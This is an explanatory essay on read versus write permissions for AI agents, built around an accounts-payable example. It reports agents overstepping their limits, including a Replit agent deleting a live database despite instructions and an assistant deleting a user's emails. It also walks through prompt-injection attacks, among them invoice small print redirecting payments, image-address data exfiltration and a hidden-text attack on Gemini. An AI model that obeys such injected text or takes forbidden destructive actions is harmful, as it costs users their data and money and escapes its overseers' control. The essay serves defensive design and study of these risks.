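# Read and write permissions for AI agents: internal logs, financial records and outside parties

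## What it means for an AI agent to read and to write

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools (functions such as "search this mailbox" or "pay this supplier") in a loop until it has finished a task that someone gave it in ordinary words. Whoever deploys the agent decides which tools it may call and what it may use them on. The oldest way to divide such permissions, familiar from shared computer files, is into read and write. If an agent can only read, a person can check its answer before acting on it, whereas an agent that can write can change a record, send a message or move money before anyone checks. People disagree about how much this distinction matters. Some think the risk begins when an agent can write, others judge risk by where information flows, and others by what each write affects and whether anyone can undo it.

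Suppose a company has an agent handle its accounts payable, which means checking suppliers' bills, entering them in the books and paying them. The agent has six tools. Two have names that suggest reading: `read_inbox` fetches messages from the mailbox where invoices arrive, and `read_ledger` looks up entries in the company's accounts. The other four have names that suggest writing: `append_run_log` adds a line to an internal log of what the agent did, `post_journal_entry` makes an entry in the accounts, `email_supplier` sends a message to a supplier, and `send_payment` instructs the bank to pay. But names are a weak guide to whether a tool reads or writes. The reason lies in what happens when an agent "calls" a tool.

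### How a tool call happens

The model itself never touches the ledger or the bank. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a contract in which the model emits a structured request and other software carries it out. That software is the runtime, the ordinary program around the model. A single call goes like this:

1. The model proposes. The runtime sends the model the task and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The model replies with a request, say to run `read_ledger` for supplier 311. Nothing has happened outside the model yet.
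2. The runtime checks. The application inspects and validates the request before it runs anything, as Aalto University's *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* sets out. How thorough the check is depends on whoever wrote the runtime. The sample programs in OpenAI's *Function calling*, which fetch a horoscope, compare the name of the requested function with the one they know and then run it. They also declare a format for the arguments, but a payment of 48,000 euros fits the same format as a payment of 4,800.
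3. A credential authorises the call. The runtime attaches a token, key or password that the outside system accepts as proof of authority. The model has no need to see it.
4. The outside system acts. The bank receives a valid credential and a well-formed instruction. It receives nothing about the invoice that the model was working from, or about why the model wanted the payment.
5. The result returns. The runtime adds the tool's output to the conversation and runs the model again on the whole of it. The model then proposes another call or gives its final answer.

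In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) stress that the runtime, the program between the model and its tools, is regular and deterministic, unlike the model. A payment limit written into the runtime therefore applies every time, while one written into the model's instructions applies only when the model follows them.

Some tools, such as web search, run on the model provider's servers, and Anthropic distinguishes these from tools that run in the customer's own application. When the model calls a tool on the provider's servers, the call runs without first passing through the customer's runtime. OpenAI also offers a mode in which the model writes a short program that makes the calls. According to OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, this program can reach outside systems only through the tools that the developer enabled for that request.

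Step 4 is the one that matters for permissions, because a check must run before it to prevent a bad write rather than just find it afterwards.

### Read and write, safe and idempotent

A read is a tool call meant to return information without changing the system it queries. A write creates, changes, deletes or sends something outside the model's context (the text the model is working from). The test is whether the call changed the system, which for a ledger, for example, means comparing its contents before and after the call.

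The words "meant to" matter in that definition, for a reason familiar from decades of experience with the web. Every web request carries a method, a word such as GET or POST that identifies the kind of request. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the standard that defines these methods, calls a method safe if the client neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. GET, which fetches a page, is a safe method.

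A safe request may still change something. Most servers add a line to an access log after every request, safe or not, and the log can fill the storage and bring the server down. Clicking on an advertisement sends a safe request that often charges the advertiser's account. The client didn't ask for either change, so under the standard it isn't accountable for them. `read_ledger` is a read in this sense. The accounting system may record who looked at which account, and a company that rents the system may pay for each lookup. An agent stuck in a loop could then run up a substantial bill without writing anything.

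Fielding and colleagues give two reasons for distinguishing safe methods from unsafe ones. The distinction lets search-engine crawlers and browsers that preload pages work without risking damage. It also lets client software restrict its automatic use of unsafe methods when it is processing content it has no reason to trust. An agent going through a mailbox is in much the same position.

The standard also defines a request as idempotent if sending it several times has the same intended effect as sending it once. IANA's official list of methods, the *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), shows whether each method has each of the two properties, and the six tools fit into it as follows.

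| Method | What it asks the server to do | Safe | Idempotent | Accounts-payable tools of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GET | Return a resource | Yes | Yes | `read_inbox`, `read_ledger` |
| PUT | Replace a resource with the version supplied | No | Yes | None |
| DELETE | Remove a resource | No | Yes | None |
| POST | Process the content supplied, for instance by creating or appending something | No | No | `append_run_log`, `post_journal_entry`, `email_supplier`, `send_payment` |

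Each of the agent's four write operations adds something, so repeating one creates a duplicate. The agent has no tool that overwrites or deletes anything.

Idempotence matters most when a connection fails. Suppose the runtime sends a payment instruction and the line drops before the bank replies. The runtime can't tell whether the bank has paid. Fielding and colleagues advise against automatically retrying a non-idempotent request unless the client can tell that the first one never took effect, or knows that a repeat will do no harm. Payment services commonly make repeats safe by using a unique key for each instruction, so that if the bank receives the same key twice, it pays only once. An idempotent request can still do harm, however. DELETE is idempotent, but a single request is enough to delete a record.

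The methods do not divide exactly into reads and writes either. Some searches need more input than fits comfortably in a web address, so developers send them by POST, and a firewall that blocked every POST would block those searches too. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft standard, proposes a new method that marks such requests as safe and idempotent.

### The name, the code and the credential

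Checking the tool's name, its code or its credential can lead to different answers about whether the agent can change the ledger through `read_ledger`.

A model chooses its tools by their names and descriptions, which developers write. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool called `write_file`, described as writing content to a file. Its code does that, but it also sends the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics service. On a confidential project this may leak private data, even if the developer meant no harm. The web has a similar problem. Some editing software puts the action in the address, as in "page?do=delete", so that a GET request, which is classed as safe because it should only read, deletes a page. A crawler that follows every link on the site will then delete pages as it goes. Fielding and colleagues make the site owner responsible for blocking such actions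 when they are requested by a safe method. For agents, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, lets a tool's author label it as read-only, but relying on that label means trusting the author.

Reading the code reveals more about what a tool does but may still not show what a particular call will do, because the effect can depend on the arguments. The same file-writing function can save a test in the project folder or overwrite a settings file in the user's home directory. Adam and colleagues note that an analysis of the code alone has to allow for every possible path. They would therefore combine it with a sandbox, a wrapper that checks the actual path when the write happens. Similarly, `send_payment` runs the same code whether it pays the right account or the wrong one.

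An agent's access also depends on the credential its tools use. Suppose the developer connected `read_ledger` through a bookkeeper's login because it was at hand, and that login can also post entries. This causes no trouble while the tool's code runs only lookups. But if someone later lets the model write its own database queries, a query that changes an entry will go through. A read-only login would have blocked that query regardless of the tool's code. People often overlook the credential, but it is usually the most reliable guide to what an agent can do.

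### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs. This is fairly manageable for a phone app because the developer picks permissions from a fixed list, the app does a fixed set of things, and an analyst can check the permissions against what the app does. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain that agents are harder because their task comes from a user's sentence and the next sentence may call for something else, so an analyst has no fixed program to examine.

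Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers discuss faults in their code, and say that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. When the user next asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. The runtime could wipe the model's context and determine the permissions again, which is secure but loses what the agent had learned. Or it could keep the context and set the new permissions while the context still contains text from strangers. Christodorescu and colleagues consider how to do this securely an open research problem.

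Google's *Focus on Agents*, which maps the risks of AI agents, treats least privilege as an upper bound on an agent's tools and actions, within which permissions adapt to each request. The upper bound for the accounts-payable agent might be all six tools, but a request to list the invoices due on Friday needs only two of them.

### Prompt injection, confidentiality and integrity

In the last step of a tool call, the result goes into the same context as the user's instructions, and the model may mistake a passage in it for an instruction. This is called prompt injection. For example, an attacker might send an invoice with a small-print instruction to pay all open bills to a new account.

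Filtering out everything that looks like an instruction would not work, because agents often have to act on what they find. An agent summarising one GitLab issue may notice that it depends on another and sensibly summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a useful adjustment from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. This distinction is hard to apply in accounts payable, where even an honest invoice is a stranger's request for money and includes an account number. The model itself is not a dependable safeguard either. Christodorescu and colleagues note that if it refuses improper requests 99% of the time, an attacker can work on the remaining 1%.

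The damage can be to what computer security calls confidentiality or integrity. Confidentiality fails when someone learns what they shouldn't. If `email_supplier` sends one supplier the prices that another charges, confidentiality fails even though every record is still accurate. Integrity fails when a record becomes incorrect, for example when `post_journal_entry` enters 48,000 euros instead of 4,800. This can happen without any outsider learning anything. Google's map lists a risk of each kind, "sensitive data disclosure" and "rogue actions". Rogue actions include accidents, such as an agent emailing the wrong Mike. That accident also shares private data, so one write can cause both kinds of damage.

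Tools that are harmless on their own can also cause harm when combined. Adam and colleagues saw Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, copy a configuration file containing a private key into a new project and then publish the project, as the user had asked. Both tools worked as described, but using them in sequence published the key.

### One invoice through six calls

In this example, a packaging supplier sends an invoice for 4,800 euros, and the agent handles it without a mistake. We can examine what, if anything, each call creates.

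1. `read_inbox`: a copy of the invoice is in the model's context and, if the company rents the model, on the provider's machines. The mail server may have a new line in its access log. It may also have marked the message as read, which is a trifle unless a clerk works from the unread ones.
2. `read_ledger`: the context now also holds the matching purchase order, the supplier's bank details and whatever else the lookup returned. The accounts are as they were.
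3. `append_run_log`: the internal log has a new line, which records that the invoice matches the order. This is the first thing the agent has asked any system to keep, and it will outlast the run.
4. `post_journal_entry`: the accounts have a debit of 4,800 euros to packaging costs and a credit of 4,800 euros to accounts payable. The company's books now show a debt that they did not show a minute ago, and anyone who draws up a balance sheet tonight will include it.
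5. `email_supplier`: a message announcing the payment is in the supplier's mailbox, where the company cannot delete it. The supplier may already be acting on it, for instance by releasing the next delivery.
6. `send_payment`: the bank has an instruction, and once it has carried that out the company has 4,800 euros less and the supplier 4,800 euros more.

At this point the ledger still shows the debt as open. To close it, the agent must call `post_journal_entry` again, with a debit to accounts payable and a credit to cash. If the run breaks off between the payment and that entry, the agent will find an unpaid invoice for 4,800 euros in the ledger on its next run and may well pay it again.

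## The view that permission to write is the dividing line

Many developers let an agent read whatever its task calls for but require special permission for it to write. *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime built this way. A flag on each tool shows whether it is read-only, and in the strictest working mode the runtime refuses every tool not marked read-only. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends read-only access as the default for any agent.

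Under this rule the accounts-payable agent would keep `read_inbox` and `read_ledger` and lose the other four tools, or use them only with a person's approval. It could still do a good part of the job, such as matching invoices to purchase orders, noticing that a supplier's bank details have changed, and listing the bills for a clerk to pay.

### A mistaken write takes effect first

Suppose the agent looks up supplier 113 instead of supplier 311 and reports that an invoice for 4,800 euros matches no order. The answer is wrong, but the accounts are unchanged, and a clerk who knows the supplier can check the ledger and reject the answer. If the agent makes the same mistake in `send_payment`, supplier 113 may have the money before anyone notices. The model's error is no worse in the second case, but nobody checks it before it takes effect.

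In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of the company SaaStr, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. If the agent's login had been read-only, the agent could have made the same misjudgement, but the database would have rejected the command.

Deletions of this kind are common among publicly reported failures. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected reports of agent incidents since January 2025 and found 72 that met its criteria and had caused harm in actual use. Data loss was the most frequent harm, with 32 cases, while the agent disclosed data in 10. In 62 of the 72 incidents, there was no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task.

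This supports the two-way rule, though less firmly than it seems from the numbers, because a company soon notices that its database is gone but may never find out that its agent has leaked a price list. The balance also shifts towards disclosure when researchers look for weaknesses. Wang and colleagues list 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products already on sale. Of the 76 that used prompt injection, 44 disclosed data and 27 changed systems without authorisation.

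The argument also depends on someone checking the answer. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events. In 36 of them, a person acted on an AI system's output, and real harm followed in 31 of those cases. That proportion is weak evidence of how often people are misled, because wrong answers caught in time are rarely reported as incidents. But the cases show that people may act on an answer they had the chance to reject.

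The argument also doesn't show that reads are safe when the agent can write. If `read_ledger` returns the wrong supplier's bank details, the agent may use them in `send_payment` a second later, before any clerk sees them. The protection comes from the chance to check the result before a write, so it exists only if the agent has no write tools or has to stop before using them.

### Repeating and rehearsing

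A clerk who doubts a lookup can have the agent run it again, or have a different model read the same mailbox and compare the two answers. The company can test a read-only agent on last year's invoices, using the real ledger, and check how often it agrees with the clerks' decisions. Writes are harder to repeat and to test in advance, as the six tools show.

| Tool | After a mistake | If the agent runs it again | Where the company can rehearse it |
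|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | The model works from the wrong message | It gets the same message | The real mailbox |
| `read_ledger` | The model works from the wrong entry | It gets the same entry, unless someone has changed it | The real ledger |
| `append_run_log` | The log has a false line | The log has two lines | A test log |
| `post_journal_entry` | The accounts are wrong until someone corrects them | The accounts show the debt twice | A copy of the accounts |
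| `email_supplier` | The supplier has been told something untrue | The supplier gets two messages | A test mailbox, where no supplier reacts |
| `send_payment` | The wrong party has the money | The bank may pay twice | A test version of the bank's system, if there is one |

Rehearsing a write therefore requires a copy, and someone has to make sure that the copy is separate. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit incident offline to see whether current models would repeat it. In their version, the agent has to repair a search function and then rehearses the change by running the project's tests. The tests use the live site's database, and their first step is to recreate a table in it, which wipes 1,206 records. Models from four companies wiped the records in about half of the sessions. In a second version, the only difference was that the tests used a temporary database, and the records stayed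 intact in all 15 sessions.

Programmers seem to think about writes in much the same way. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to allow an agent, some interviewees were less comfortable granting write permissions. They also relied on backups and Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, to recover from mistakes. Writes they can undo apparently worry them less, which is a reason to doubt that all writes belong in one class.

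### A rule that someone can audit

An auditor can apply the two-way rule without understanding the model, what an invoice said, or why the agent thought a payment was due. For the accounts-payable agent, she only needs to mark each of its six tools as read or write and check the credentials to confirm that the login behind `read_ledger` cannot post entries.

Sorting tools into reads and writes is quick even for larger sets. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's tool calls with a plan and flags those that don't fit. Many of its false alarms came from calls that only looked something up. Its designers therefore sorted the 69 tools in AgentDojo, a set of tests for prompt injection, once by hand from their descriptions. They counted 44 as local reads, which look up the user's own mail,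 files or bank data, and 24 as writes or other outward actions. The system then let local reads through unchecked, on the reasoning that an injected read does no harm unless the agent goes on to write or send something. The designers kept the remaining tool, `get_webpage`, under audit because, although it reads a page from the internet, an agent can leak private data by putting it in the address it requests.

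Letting reads through also saves a lot of checking. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on 16 models in which agents could reach apps other than those assigned to them. On average, they read from such an app in 76.4% of runs and wrote to one in 23.9%. A reviewer who checked every such read would have had to open about three-quarters of the runs. Writes were also more closely associated with failure than reads were, and the task's evaluator failed 83.7% of the runs that contained one. But this doesn't show that the writes caused the failures. Most of the writes sent or created something, often a message to the person who had set the task, and an agent may send such a message because it is already stuck.

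This rule is simple, but it puts `append_run_log` and `send_payment` in the same class. If the company asks a clerk to approve both, most of the requests she sees will be for harmless log lines, and she may stop reading them before a bad payment arrives.

### Agents are acquiring more tools that act

If permission to write is the dividing line, it matters how many agents already have it. Stein (2026) studied 177,436 public tools in *How are AI agents used?*, a paper for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI. Developers had published the tools on 19,388 Model Context Protocol servers, which are small programs that each offer one or more tools.

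Stein sorted the tools into three classes that NIST, the US standards institute, had proposed. Perception tools access and read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools directly change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned the classes from each tool's name, description and input format and a summary of its server. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning then classified samples without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with it 81% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. This level of agreement is good enough to show a broad trend but too low for setting one company's permissions, because about one label in five would be in doubt.

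Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on two large software registries, which covered 3,854 of the servers. Action tools' share of use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a shorter account of the same research, gives the starting figure as 24%. The rise was steeper among servers published by registered companies, from 21% to 71%. Perception tools remain the largest class, at about half of all published tools, but developers download action tools more.

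However, Stein counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, and did not observe whether an agent ever called the tools. If a server has four tools that read files and six that change them, a developer who downloads it only to read files adds six uses to the action total. On one of the two registries, 13 servers also accounted for 79.3% of downloads, so a few wrong labels on popular servers could shift the result.

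The collection leaves out tools that companies build for their own systems and never publish. Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) covers a later and larger collection of 696,291 public tools, but it also leaves out private ones, and it measures what developers offer rather than what anyone uses. An agent with access to one company's ledger and bank account would probably rely on private tools, so neither collection provides much evidence of how common such agents are.

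The action class is also broad. It includes file edits, bank transfers and even logging in, and the number of public tools that can make payments is growing quickly. Memory tools count as reasoning, although an agent that stores a note for its next run has written something that lasts. So the 65% is only a rough measure of writing, and it doesn't measure harm. With two-thirds of downloads already in one class, a two-way division becomes less informative for regulators each year. Stein suggests that future work separate actions by how long they last, how consequential they are and whether anyone can reverse them.

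### Browsers and shells

The main objection to the two-way rule is that some tools can either read or write, depending on how the agent uses them. A shell, which is a program that runs typed commands, can list the files in a folder or delete them. A click in a browser may open an invoice or pay it. If the company replaced its six tools with a single browser logged in to the accounts and the bank, the auditor's list would have one line, and she could not tell from it whether the agent was looking up a balance or emptying the account.

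Stein found that general-purpose tools, which work in open environments such as the web or a whole computer, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the 16 months. Stein also found that 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved action capabilities, but the method cannot classify what agents then do with these tools.

General-purpose tools also make it harder to establish afterwards what happened. An assistant called OpenClaw deleted more than 200 of its user's emails after condensing its conversation history and losing her instruction to suggest deletions without making them. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers how an insurer could check such a case. A record of calls and approvals would show each unapproved deletion if the assistant used a tool made for deleting mail, but only an unapproved shell command if it used a shell.

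A defender of the two-way rule can reply that a general-purpose tool must count as write access. People grant a permission before the agent uses it, so they have to judge it by the most the agent could do with it. Sorting each command by its apparent purpose would also be unreliable. In the rebuilt Replit incident, the command that did the damage ran a set of tests, which most people would take for a check.

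This reply keeps the rule simple, but it applies write controls to many agents that only look things up. If those controls require a person's approval, agents may complete fewer tasks. Wang and colleagues tested a defence in which a simulated user approved only the actions that the task called for. None of the five models caused harm in its 27 sessions with this defence, but GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of its 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence.

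The company can avoid some of this burden by restricting what the tool can reach. A shell with a read-only login, no ability to change files and no network connection is a reading tool, whatever the agent types. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise measures an agent's reach by its credentials, file permissions and network routes as well as its tools. The reply is sound if it counts a general-purpose tool as write access except when the tool cannot write to anything it can reach.

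### Comparing incident rates

The case for the two-way rule would be much stronger with evidence that read-only agents cause fewer or smaller losses than write-capable agents doing comparable work. To test this, a company could randomly divide its incoming invoices between two agents built on the same model. One agent would have all six tools, while the other would only read, and a clerk would make the entries and payments it recommended. The company would compare errors and losses per thousand invoices, including the clerk's mistakes. Otherwise, the read-only agent would look safer merely because someone else made the payments.

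A limited search found no such comparison. The registry kept by Kumar and colleagues cannot be used to make one, because it lists the agent's tool access as unknown in all 487 records and does not count the agents that ran without incident. Wang and colleagues ran controlled experiments, but their controls removed the hazard, such as the shared database, and left the agent's permission to write in place.

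*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) comes closer, with simulated agents that repair faults in online services. Agents free to choose their own actions caused harm in 77% of simulated incidents, compared with 24% for agents limited to a fixed set of repair actions. This result favours narrow write permissions, but both kinds of agent could write, so the experiment did not test what happens when an agent has no write permission.

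In a survey by Teleport (2026), a company that sells identity software for computer infrastructure, 76% of organisations whose AI systems had excessive permissions had experienced incidents, against 17% of those that enforced least privilege (Infosecurity Magazine, *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*). However, excessive permissions can include too much read access as well as too much write access. The survey is based on interviews with 205 security and platform leaders, and its overall incident figure includes incidents that they strongly suspected but had not confirmed, according to InfoQ (2026). Organisations that control permissions well may also be more careful in other ways.

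Better incident reports would help. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends recording which actions each tool allows and which ones the agent took or attempted. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that both matter because an agent may have access to a tool that it didn't use in the incident. For example, if the accounts-payable agent emailed one supplier's prices to another and the report recorded only the agent's permissions, a reader might attribute the incident to `send_payment`, which the agent never called.

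## The view that reading can do as much harm as writing

Someone who judges risk by where information flows would ask what the accounts-payable agent reads, in what combination, and who sees the result, even if the agent has only `read_inbox` and `read_ledger`. Someone who judges risk mainly by write access would consider that agent fairly safe.

Reading can do harm in two ways. It exposes the model to prompt injection, since anyone with the company's invoice address can send text that the model will read. It also brings secrets, such as the ledger's prices and bank details, into the model's context, and they can then leak through any channel that leads out of the company. In the accounts-payable agent, `read_inbox` brings in text from strangers and `read_ledger` supplies most of the secrets, so either tool would be much less dangerous without the other.

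### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, gives the best-known statement of this view in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He warns against giving one agent all three of these: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data to outsiders. An attacker who controls some of the untrusted content can tell the model to collect the private data and send it out. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of such attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. He advises people who connect their own tools to avoid the combination altogether.

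Two of the three capabilities are kinds of reading, and the danger of each permission depends on which others the agent has. An agent that reads invoices and emails suppliers can do some harm, but an attacker can steal much less through it until someone adds `read_ledger`. A single tool can also supply all three capabilities. Willison describes a GitHub connector that could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private code, and expose that code by proposing changes. According to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, risk depends on the session as a whole, and a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself.

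Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and turns it into a rule for developers. Until research finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

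If a task needs all three, and the agent cannot restart with an empty context partway through, Meta wants a person to supervise it, or some other reliable check.

Willison's test covers only theft, because it counts only communication that could carry data away, while Meta's rule also counts changes of state and so covers damage too. An agent with `read_inbox`, `read_ledger` and `post_journal_entry`, but no way to reach anyone outside, passes Willison's test because no data can leave. It fails Meta's, and rightly, because a forged invoice could lead the model to post a false entry. But it would also fail if `append_run_log` replaced `post_journal_entry`, since adding a log line changes state too. Read literally, the Rule of Two treats a log line like a payment, which is also the weakness of the plain division into reads and writes.

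Meta's rule is more flexible in another respect, because it lets an agent change its combination of properties during a session. An agent might search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's systems. For the accounts-payable agent with all six tools, a developer could remove any one of the properties by accepting invoices only from trusted senders, confining the agent to test data, or holding its entries, messages and payments for approval. An agent confined to test data could not pay real bills. Accepting only trusted senders gives limited protection, because an attacker who has taken over a supplier's mailbox writes from a trusted address. The remaining option is approval, but Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

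### How fetching a page can send data out

A web address can carry data as well as identify a page. Whatever follows the question mark in `logo.png?d=4800` goes to the server with the request, and a server that keeps an access log will usually store it. To steal data, an attacker only has to get someone's software to request an address on the attacker's server with the data added at the end. The HTTP standard classes this kind of request, a GET, as safe because it isn't meant to change anything on the server, but the server's owner can still read the data in the address.

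Willison counts any web request, any image that loads and any link that a user might click as a possible way out. Even the accounts-payable agent with only its two read tools could leak prices like this, if the clerk reads its reports in a window that loads images automatically:

1. An attacker sends an invoice. Its small print tells the model to look up what the company pays for packaging and to end its report with a logo from the attacker's server, with the prices added to the logo's address.
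2. The model calls `read_ledger` and writes the report as instructed.
3. The clerk opens the report, and the window requests the logo.
4. The attacker's server logs the address, and he reads the prices there.

The agent called no write tool, and the clerk only opened a report. The leak would fail if the window showed plain text or loaded images only from the company's own servers. The company's safety therefore depends on a setting in the display program, which nobody would list among the agent's tools.

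Researchers have shown the same kind of leak in real products. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2025) includes a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor on Antigravity, Google's programming environment. An online integration guide contained instructions in letters one pixel high. Google's Gemini model followed them, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by having a browser agent visit a malicious site.

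In his essay on the trifecta, Willison lists 17 findings of this type in widely used systems, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in mid-2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route out. A malicious instruction might still make the model collect data, but the model had nowhere to send it. Christodorescu and colleagues include an attack that drew data out of Microsoft Copilot among their 11 case studies. They trace it to a flaw in information flow and to violations of least privilege and complete mediation, the principle that a system must check every access. Closing the route out does not by itself correct excessive access, so if someone later connects a tool that can reach the web, an attacker could again get the data out.

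### Reading up and reading down

Computer scientists knew long before language models that one cannot judge a read permission without also considering where the program can write. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula drew up rules for computers that held secrets of different grades. Every program has a clearance and every file a grade. A program may not "read up", which means opening a file graded above its clearance, or "write down", which means putting anything into a file graded below its clearance. The ban on writing down stops a program that has read a secret from copying it into an unclassified file, whether by design or by accident.

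Kenneth Biba reversed these rules in 1977 to protect accuracy instead of secrecy. He graded files and programs by how far they could be trusted. A program may not read down, because it would take in less trustworthy material, or write up, because it could spoil something more trustworthy. Biba also described a looser version in which a program may read anything, but its grade falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read.

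This looser version suits an agent, since a model's context fills up as it works. To apply both sets of rules to the accounts-payable agent, the company has to grade its systems. Suppose the ledger and the internal log are secret, but messages to suppliers and payments are not, the latter because the payee can read a payment's reference line. Suppose also that the ledger and the bank account must contain only trustworthy data, while nobody relies on the log or a supplier's mailbox. An invoice is untrustworthy, but it reveals nothing its sender doesn't know. The clerk's request is trustworthy and contains no secrets.

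| What the model has read | Writes that protect secrecy (Bell and LaPadula) | Writes that protect accuracy (Biba) | Writes that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the clerk's request | All four | All four | All four |
| The request and the ledger | `append_run_log`, `post_journal_entry` | All four | `append_run_log`, `post_journal_entry` |
| The request and an invoice | All four | `append_run_log`, `email_supplier` | `append_run_log`, `email_supplier` |
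| The request, the ledger and an invoice | `append_run_log`, `post_journal_entry` | `append_run_log`, `email_supplier` | `append_run_log` |

An agent that has read only the ledger may still post entries to it. Once the agent has also opened an invoice, it may still read the ledger but may no longer post entries. It can then write only to its log, and only if the company has graded the log correctly.

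Rules this strict would stop the agent from doing its job, because paying invoices means letting a stranger's text affect the company's bank account. A working system needs exceptions for items that someone has checked. If a clerk confirms that an invoice is genuine, the company can raise its grade and let the agent enter it. If she approves a message to a supplier, the company accepts that whatever the message reveals is no longer secret from that supplier. The theory shows which steps need her approval, but not how often she will have to give it.

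### Tightening permissions after a read

The simplest modern defence follows Biba's looser version. The post on the Model Context Protocol's blog suggests that the runtime could treat a session as tainted once a tool has returned untrusted content, and require more approvals from then on. It could also block tools that reach the outside world in any session that has opened private data. This is easy to program because it only needs a record of which tools have run. But it is too coarse for accounts payable, where the agent opens an invoice in its first call and so would spend nearly all of every run under the tighter rules.

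A finer approach tracks individual values instead of whole sessions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two designs of this kind, CaMeL and FIDES. In both, the agent first writes a program to carry out the user's task. Ordinary code analysis can then establish what the program does and where each value in it comes from, and so whether it fits what the user wanted.

To pay the packaging supplier's invoice, the program might take the amount from it, look up the supplier's account number in the ledger and pass both to `send_payment`. A check on where each value came from would allow this, because only the amount comes from the invoice. It would refuse a program that also took the account number from the invoice. Small print in the invoice could not add another payment, because the program's steps would already be fixed. But the check does not establish whether a value is correct. If the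 supplier bills 48,000 euros for goods worth 4,800, the program will send the wrong amount unless it also compares the invoice with the purchase order.

These designs also assume that each tool has a clear meaning, as `send_payment` does. A browser agent works through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks would be of little use for stopping payments. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that applies its rules to the web requests that the clicks produce. A request to a bank's payment page has the same meaning however the agent sends it. The website's operators have to supply information about what its requests do.

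*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example close to accounts payable. A user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains a line directing the money to account C. The paper treats what the user and the system's operator provide as trusted material. Everything the agent reads while working is outside material, and so is any text it writes after that reading. An action is acceptable if trusted material authorises both the operation and its target, while details such as the amount may come from outside material. The agent may therefore take the amount from the invoice, but not the account.

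A clerk who asks the agent to "pay the bills due on Friday" names no accounts, so the agent must find them in the ledger. Under the division that Yan and colleagues use, the result of a ledger lookup is outside material, like any other tool output. Someone would have to decide that the supplier accounts in the ledger count as trusted, and then make sure that nobody can change them on the basis of an email.

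PROVISO does not enforce the rule directly. It is a controller that has learned from the outcomes of earlier decisions, and it compares the agent's proposed action with an alternative, such as a refusal or a payment to account B. Its designers wanted to avoid a common fault of other defences, which either let the bad payment through or block the whole task and leave the invoice unpaid. They tested it on four tasks:

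- In judging whether a single tool call was unsafe, it scored 7.07 points higher than the best competing defence on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of unsafe calls caught.
- In detecting malicious skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install into an agent, its lead was 13.84 points.
- In prompt injection, tested on AgentDojo, and in misuse by the agent's own user, no competing defence did better on both security and usefulness. A rival could still block more attacks by completing fewer tasks.

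The AgentDojo result is harder to apply to payments. In that test, the controller chose between two complete runs after both had finished in a restored copy of the test environment. A company could copy its accounts, but it would also need a test version of the bank. Without one, the controller could only release or refuse the payment that the agent proposed. A learned controller also relies on estimated probabilities, so, like the products Willison distrusts, it will miss some attacks.

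### If theft is really a write

Much of this evidence fits the view that writing is the dividing line, provided someone labels the tools correctly. Stolen data has to leave through some channel, and a call that sends the company's prices to a stranger's server is an external write, even if it uses GET and is named `fetch_page`. With that label, the browser visit in the Antigravity demonstration would have needed write permission. The vendors' fixes support this view, because they mostly closed the outward route and left the assistants able to read. The designers of the auditing system that let AgentDojo's local reads through unchecked applied the same reasoning when they kept `get_webpage` under audit.

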